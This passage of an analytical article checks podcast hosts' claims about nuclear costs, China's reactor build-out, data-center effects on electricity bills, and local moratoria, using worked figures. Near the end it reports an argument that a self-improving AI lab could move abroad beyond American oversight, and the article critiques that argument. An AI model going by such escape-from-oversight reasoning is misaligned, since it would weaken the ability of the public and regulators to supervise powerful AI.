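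Even that projection is small next to the hundreds of thousands of deaths a year that researchers attribute to air pollution from coal, so Friedberg's conclusion that nuclear power is comparatively safe holds despite his bad figures. But a town deciding whether to host a reactor also has reason to care about evacuation and lasting contamination. About 350,000 people had to leave their homes because of Chernobyl, and more than 150,000 because of Fukushima. When Palihapitiya asked why the region around Chernobyl was still uninhabited, Friedberg acknowledged that it would stay radioactive for a long time.

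### What new reactors cost

Citing the International Energy Agency, Friedberg has given the cost of nuclear electricity as $65 per megawatt-hour (6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour) in China, $105 (10.5 cents) in the United States and $140 (14 cents) in the European Union. Such figures usually spread the costs of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces in its lifetime.

These numbers undercut his forecast that nuclear power would bring Chinese prices down to 4 or 5 cents. They are also a problem for his American plan, because 10.5 cents is well above what large American factories pay now, even before delivery costs are added. New reactors could increase the supply of American electricity without lowering its price at that cost.

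Most of the expense is in construction. In 2022 Friedberg put the cost of a Chinese station at about $3 billion, in a remark quoted by All-In Predictions. The two newest American reactors, AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together and were finished seven years late. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes a $120 billion framework for eight more reactors with a combined capacity of about 9.4 GW. If that money covers the full cost, they will cost about $12,800 per kilowatt. At Friedberg's price, a 1 GW Chinese station would cost about $3,000 per kilowatt.

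Suppose the owner has to recover 7% of the construction cost each year. At a capacity factor of 90%, one kilowatt of capacity produces 7,884 kWh a year, so construction adds

- United States: $12,800 × 0.07 ÷ 7,884 kWh = 11.4 cents per kWh
- China: $3,000 × 0.07 ÷ 7,884 kWh = 2.7 cents per kWh.

Fuel, staff and maintenance add a few cents. Friedberg's 4 to 5 cents is therefore conceivable for a Chinese reactor built at his price. In the United States, construction alone would cost more than twice that. Friedberg's case depends on American construction getting cheaper with practice, which may happen, but faster licensing would provide only a small part of the saving.

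### How many reactors China is building

Friedberg's figures for China's plans have changed several times:

| When | What he said China would build |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 140 stations over 30 years |
| 2022 | 400 plants over a couple of decades |
| July 2024 | about 300 reactors, with around 500 GW of capacity |
| October 2024 | 300 GW from 300 facilities |
| January 2025 | "dozens or hundreds" of advanced reactors such as pebble beds |

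The figure of 400 resembles an old projection. The Carnegie Endowment's *Future of Nuclear Power in China* (2018) says that some quasi-official projections from before Fukushima had 400 or more plants by 2050, but that they had since fallen by half. The July 2024 figures are inconsistent, because 300 reactors would have to average almost 1.7 GW each to supply 500 GW, about the size of the largest reactors in the world.

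China had 58 reactors at the end of 2024, with about 61 GW of capacity. Around 30 more were under construction, and approved projects brought the total to just over 100. All-In Predictions cites industry goals of 110 GW by 2030 and 200 GW by 2040, and says the government has approved at least ten reactors a year since 2022. If approvals continue at ten a year for two more decades, China would approve its 300th reactor in the mid-2040s, which makes Friedberg's figure of 300 plausible for around 2050.

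His January 2025 claim about pebble beds is wrong. Almost all the reactors China is building are large and water-cooled. Shidao Bay was its only commercial pebble-bed plant, though the government had approved another high-temperature gas reactor in 2024.

Nuclear power also explains little of China's abundant electricity. Running at 90% of full power, the country's 61 GW of reactors produce about 480 TWh a year, less than 5% of its electricity. China is building more reactors than any other country, but it is adding other kinds of power plants faster. The wind and solar plants it added in 2025 alone should produce about 760 TWh a year.

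### Three forecasts

Friedberg predicted that a uranium fund would be the best-performing asset of 2024 and called it "easy money". All-In Predictions reports that the fund lost about 0.5% that year, while the S&P 500 index of American shares returned about 25%. He later said he had based the pick on growing energy demand, but Summify's *Uranium ETF* gives his reasons as armed conflict and investors' interest in environmental goals.

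His forecast for 2025 was more accurate. He expected the United States to announce a nuclear build-out, helped by deregulation and new technology, and it did, though announcing reactors is much easier than building them.

In January 2025 he also said the country had "only a couple of months" to start building the industry that would make advanced reactors, or it would be "hugely disadvantaged" in energy costs and AI. All-In Predictions lists this as an open forecast for the next decade. The deadline makes little sense, because reactors take years to build and a delay of a few months could hardly decide the outcome.

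### From orders to electricity

President Trump signed executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. In one, he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to work faster and treat the spread of nuclear power as part of its mission. The orders also aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, according to All-In Predictions. In June 2025 the NRC more than halved the hourly fees it charges developers of advanced reactors, as a 2024 law required. That September, Energy Secretary Chris Wright appeared at the hosts' annual summit. Speak's *Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the Future of American Energy* opens with a promise that the "long talked about nuclear renaissance" would finally happen.

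Licensing has since become easier. *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) explains that the updated design includes lessons from Vogtle, where the NRC had to approve nearly 200 license amendments. A future builder can use the updated version without asking for the same changes again, but still needs approval for each site before building a reactor there.

Closed plants that are being restarted are the closest to producing power. Larson (2026) counts three in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*. The most advanced is Palisades, an 805-megawatt plant in Michigan that closed in 2022. Workers began loading fuel in August 2026 but had to stop when a fuel assembly tilted over. In October, Energy Secretary Wright said he hoped the plant would restart by the end of November and predicted that it would do so by the end of the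 year (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). On November 30, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that all the fuel was in place. The operator still had to finish its tests, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

The other two restarts are the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together the three plants have about 2.3 GW of capacity and would generate about 18 TWh a year, a little over 1% of the growth in demand that forecasters expect by 2030. The restarts are useful, but the country has few other closed reactors that could be restarted.

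New large reactors are further off. In 2025 Westinghouse set out plans to have ten AP1000s under construction by 2030. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) reports that the federal government has conditionally committed to lend $17.5 billion for parts that take years to make. The loans would cover five projects that have not yet been identified, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Plans to Loan $17.5 Billion to Boost Nuclear Reactor Construction*. The $120 billion framework with South Korea doesn't specify sites either. Some of these plans may overlap with one another or with the Kentucky proposal, so adding up their gigawatts could count the same reactors twice.

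SMRs have made more visible progress. Trump wanted three advanced test reactors to reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026, and four did, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo Atomics reached it eight months after breaking ground in Idaho. This partly answers Palihapitiya, because American companies now have reactors that people can inspect. But he had asked for a test of whether a reactor would cool itself in an emergency, and Aalo's "zero-power" test made too little heat to show that. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that an October 2026 rule lets commercial applicants submit data from federal demonstrations, which should make later tests more useful. Amazon also plans four pebble-bed reactors in Washington State, with room for eight more.

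None of these projects had delivered commercial electricity by the end of November 2026. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report* says the American target of 400 GW by 2050 relies heavily on reactors that nobody has started or even identified. The United States has finished two AP1000 reactors since 2017, and to reach the target it would have to add about 300 GW in 24 years, the equivalent of eleven AP1000s a year.

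## Data centers, household bills and construction bans

New American reactors will supply little power before the 2030s, so the data centers being built now will mostly draw on the grid or burn gas on site. Households pay for the same grid, which is why the debate about competing with China is now also about monthly bills.

### What a bill pays for

An American electricity bill covers generation, transmission (the long-distance, high-voltage network) and distribution (the local network). In 2024 Palihapitiya overstated the grid's share by putting generation at about 5 of the 20 cents. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes a little over half of the average price to generation. He was more accurate about why prices have risen. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that spending on wires and other grid equipment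 had driven much of the recent increase.

Most of these costs stay the same however much power the wires carry. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, and a data center then asks for another 5 TWh. If all customers pay the same rate, the result depends on what the utility has to build:

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
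| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0¢ |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 15 TWh | 6.7¢ |
| Data center needs new plants and lines | $1.8 billion | 15 TWh | 12.0¢ |
| Utility builds them, but the data center never opens | $1.8 billion | 10 TWh | 18.0¢ |

Until recently, much of the country had spare capacity. The Berkeley and Brattle researchers found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40%, largely because of data centers, and inflation-adjusted prices fell.

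PJM, the grid that serves thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, shows what happens when the spare capacity is gone. It holds auctions to pay power plants for being available at peak hours, and the cost reaches everyone's bill. The price was $29 per megawatt per day in 2024–25. For the year that began in June 2026 it is $329, the most the rules allow. A household that needs 2 kilowatts at the peak would therefore account for

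0.002 MW × $329 × 365 days ÷ 12 ≈ $20 a month,

up from less than $2. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's cost, nearly two-thirds, to existing and expected data centers. The latest auction went badly too, by Palihapitiya's account in StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), a transcript of a July episode. He said PJM had needed 7 or 8 GW and attracted "156 megawatts or something".

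Data centers can therefore lower or raise bills, but the grid's shrinking reserves make increases more likely. The Senate Energy Committee's *Ranking Member Heinrich and Energy Secretary Granholm Interview with Heatmap News* includes the criticism that federal efforts to keep old coal plants open also add to bills.

### Empty sites and peak hours

Utilities have to build years ahead for customers that may never arrive, and developers often request power for the same project in several places. In 2025 Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centers for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Connection requests soon fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Such contracts protect other customers against the outcome in the last row of the table, as long as the data center's owner stays solvent.

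A data center can also avoid much of the new construction by using less power when demand is highest. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, said on the podcast Prof G Markets that 100 hours of flexibility a year would let the grid take 100 GW of new data centers and "reduce everyone's electricity bills by 10%", according to StationLM. His capacity figure is only a little optimistic. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the grid could take 76 GW of new demand if it cut back for about 85 hours a year, or 98 GW if it cut back for about 177 hours. The 10% saving is harder to check because it depends on how regulators share the benefit.

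The cost to the data center is small. The chips and buildings of a 1 GW site cost $7.6 billion a year, so switching everything off for 100 hours would waste about $87 million, far less than waiting a year for a grid connection would. Batteries or backup generators could also keep some of the chips running during those hours.

### The case for building at home

Friedberg argues for building data centers in the United States in an undated clip, "If We Don't Build Them Here, Other Countries Will". According to Summify's paraphrase, he says all the world's data centers would fit under the tip of a pin on a world map, yet they support hundreds of thousands of jobs in construction, engineering, cooling and maintenance. He adds that those that generate their own electricity can relieve the grid and lower other customers' bills. Because fiber-optic cables can carry data centers' output from anywhere,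 he argues, a country that bans them will lose the industry without slowing its growth.

The pin comparison is accurate. On a map one meter wide, a dot one millimeter across covers a circle about 40 kilometers wide, or about 1,250 square kilometers. Meta's campus in Louisiana takes up about 9 square kilometers for at least 2 GW, and at that density 100 GW of data centers would need only 450 square kilometers. On-site power can take up many times as much land as the data center itself. Supplying an average of 1 GW from solar would require 4 GW of panels, which would cover roughly 80 square kilometers. Palihapitiya said in July that solar takes too much space in most places, so people use natural gas.

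Gas creates a different dispute with neighbors, over air pollution. Palihapitiya said Elon Musk got his Memphis data center running quickly by using truck-sized mobile turbines that avoided the usual clean-air permits. Sacks called gas one of the cleanest-burning sources of power, but turbines still emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A site with its own gas plant and no grid connection also doesn't help pay the grid's fixed costs. It can lower other people's bills only if it connects and sells surplus power, and meanwhile it competes with utilities for fuel and turbines.

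Friedberg's national jobs figure is plausible while construction lasts, and the main electricians' union has welcomed the boom. But a finished data center needs few workers. In Festus, Missouri, several council members lost their seats after approving one that was supposed to create 150 jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*. Tax revenue is a better reason for a town to approve a data center. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers and gets nearly half of its revenue from them, according to an op-ed on ArcaMax. Few places can expect that much, and many states give up some tax revenue by exempting servers from sales tax.

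### Free electricity for households

In January 2026 Friedberg proposed making household electricity free. StationLM's transcript doesn't name the speakers, but another host's reply is enough to identify him: "you're right, Freebird, we should raise their tariffs".

Friedberg started from 4 trillion kWh a year at 18 cents per kWh, which he rounded up to $750 billion. He said households use a third of the electricity, so they pay $250 billion and businesses pay $500 billion. Raising business prices by 50% would therefore cover the whole household bill. Each home would get a free allowance and pay for anything above it. Businesses would have a reason to build their own power plants, and the country would end up with more electricity.

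The problem is that 18 cents is a household price. The EIA's figures for 2024, rounded, give a different result:

| Customers | Sales | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,490 TWh | 16.5¢ | $246 billion |
| Commercial | 1,430 TWh | 12.8¢ | $183 billion |
| Industrial | 1,030 TWh | 8.1¢ | $83 billion |

Friedberg was almost exactly right about what households pay, but businesses pay only about $266 billion, a little over half of what he assumed. The necessary increase is

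$246 billion ÷ $266 billion ≈ 92%.

His 50% would be enough if the allowance covered only about half of household use, or around 430 kWh a month for an average home. That would still be a large benefit, but households would have to pay for the other half.

An increase of 92% would raise the average factory's electricity price from 8.1 to 15.6 cents. For the large energy-intensive plants in the International Energy Agency's comparison, the price would rise from 6.3 to about 12 cents, well above China's 7.7 and slightly above the European Union's 11.5. Friedberg has argued for years that countries with cheap industrial power will win, and this proposal would eliminate the United States' current price advantage.

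He would probably answer that the high price is intentional, because it would push companies to generate their own power. It probably would push data centers to do so, since their grid power would rise from Rabobank's figure of 9 to 9.5 cents to more than 17, while the bank puts on-site power at 10 to 16.5. But each company that leaves the grid also stops paying for free household electricity. If businesses that account for a third of the revenue left, the rest would have to pay about 139% more. Small shops, schools and hospitals would find it hardest to leave.

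Calacanis liked the idea because he thought the money would come from corporations that are "printing money". But data centers bought less than a tenth of the electricity sold to businesses in 2024, so most of the charge would fall on other businesses, which would pass much of it on through higher prices or lower wages. The proposal would still redistribute money to households that spend a lot on electricity and little on other things. The president also couldn't order it, because states regulate retail electricity prices.

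Palihapitiya preferred to put solar panels, batteries and heat pumps in homes, with technology companies paying through a fund of $100 billion to $200 billion. The companies would get tax benefits and what he called "a social license to operate". He said that equipping 15 million homes would take "a terawatt hour of demand off the grid". The actual reduction could be about 150 times as large, because 15 million average homes use about 156 TWh a year.

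Palihapitiya's plan would add to supply without raising factories' prices, but it would reach far fewer people. If panels and a battery cost $40,000 per home, $200 billion would equip 5 million homes, and renters would mostly miss out. The tax law he was relying on also limits its credit to solar projects that started construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027, though batteries qualify for longer. Palihapitiya himself asked how utilities would repay their bonds if homes and businesses made their own power. The customers who stayed with the utilities would have to cover the same fixed costs.

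### The companies' promises

The hosts were responding to a pledge Microsoft had made that week. The company promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the new generation and grid upgrades its data centers need, to replace the water they use, and to accept no local tax breaks or discounted power. In March 2026 the Trump administration followed with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies agreed to cover their own power costs. Both pledges are voluntary. Sacks said the large companies had never planned to rely on the grid, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's promise to pay utilities more.

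These promises deal with the new plants and lines a utility builds for a particular customer, but they do less about shortages. In PJM's auctions, a data center can pay its own bill in full and still push up everyone else's price. Palihapitiya said of Microsoft's pledge that rates would rise even if data centers paid their fair share, because utilities had underbuilt for 20 years and would be catching up.

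### Why people want to stop construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are sponsoring a bill for a national moratorium on data center construction. The bill is partly about electricity, but Sanders also argues that AI could eliminate millions of jobs, that the wealthiest people are driving the investment in their own interest, and that children may come to depend on machines for companionship. He sees a pause as a way to let democratic decisions catch up, according to Converge Digest.

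The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that a data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole service area, so the people who pay may have no vote on it. It adds that developers respond to local bans by moving to a neighboring district with weaker rules. The research group wants construction to stop until public protections are in place.

States and towns have acted first. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced that she was signing "the nation's first ever statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers", the very largest ones. She cited carbon emissions, farmland, utility bills, water and noise. In April the hosts discussed a statewide moratorium in Maine on sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul's "first ever" suggests that Maine's had not taken effect. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening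 the U.S. Data Center Boom* indicates how far the restrictions have spread. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center in their community and a majority would support a national moratorium.

Friedberg has explained the opposition in two different ways. In December 2025 he told his co-hosts that beating China was an abstract goal for people worried about their jobs and rising costs, according to Spoken Goods' *Bernie Sanders* (2025). In the episode of April 17, 2026, he argued that most Americans had seen little benefit from AI, and that data centers were the easiest part of the industry's new wealth to attack. A digest by bsbarkur (2026) calls this his "wildcard thesis". Stratechery's *The Data Center Veto* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that AI needs buildings and buildings need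 permission, which gives ordinary people a say they otherwise lack.

By July Friedberg suspected foreign influence. He compared the movement to opposition to genetically modified crops, which he wrongly said had not existed in the United States before the Russian broadcaster Russia Today launched there in 2010. Voters in Mendocino County, California, banned the growing of such crops in 2004. Sacks added that OpenAI had reported influence operations linked to China that targeted the American debate about AI. Such operations may well exist, but that doesn't show they changed many minds, and people in PJM's territory can see the higher prices on their own bills. Friedberg also complained that people believe data centers raise electricity costs even when the sites produce their own power, but sites that draw on a crowded grid often do raise costs.

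The hosts have a stronger case on water. Many newer data centers recirculate their cooling water through closed loops, although others still cool by evaporation, which consumes water.

### Where the industry could go

In August 2026 Friedberg extended the argument from data centers to the laboratories that develop AI. He argued that a lab with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, could move to any lightly regulated place with chips, power and an internet connection. The United States would then lose the lab's expertise and any oversight of it, he said. This account comes from Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

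Connectivity is the easiest of the three to find. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi, about 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 110 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, and it matters even less for training.

Power is harder, because a company needs it soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that the time it takes to get power affects returns more than energy costs or tax breaks do. American projects move faster than those in most other countries, and almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known clusters operating. Palihapitiya has since described an "explosion" of deals in Asia and especially Australia,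 but it takes years to get from a deal to a working site. A long American pause would give those countries time to catch up. Sacks estimated that New York's moratorium would delay the state's next data center by at least five years, including the time needed to restart projects.

The supply of chips is the biggest weakness in Friedberg's argument. Nvidia's best chips are subject to American export controls, and the United Arab Emirates had only just gained access to them when the hosts spoke in July. A lab that left to escape American regulation would still need American government approval for its chips, unless it used Huawei's scarcer and less efficient ones. Sacks complained in the same episode that new controls were making it harder to build even in allied countries. Physical security also matters, since a data center was among the first targets in the war with Iran, according to the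 Washington Examiner's *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs*.

Companies can also build data centers abroad without moving their labs. Their researchers, investors and many of their customers would stay in the United States, and the government would keep much of its power over the companies. This does not hold in Friedberg's scenario, but only because he assumes AI that no longer needs the researchers.

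For now, a developer facing a local ban is more likely to try a nearby county than to go abroad. AI Now gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Local bans that only relocate projects don't contradict Friedberg's January 2025 forecast that the national build-out was "obviously going to happen with or without government involvement", as recorded by All-In Predictions. A federal moratorium would be a much harder test of that forecast, because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.
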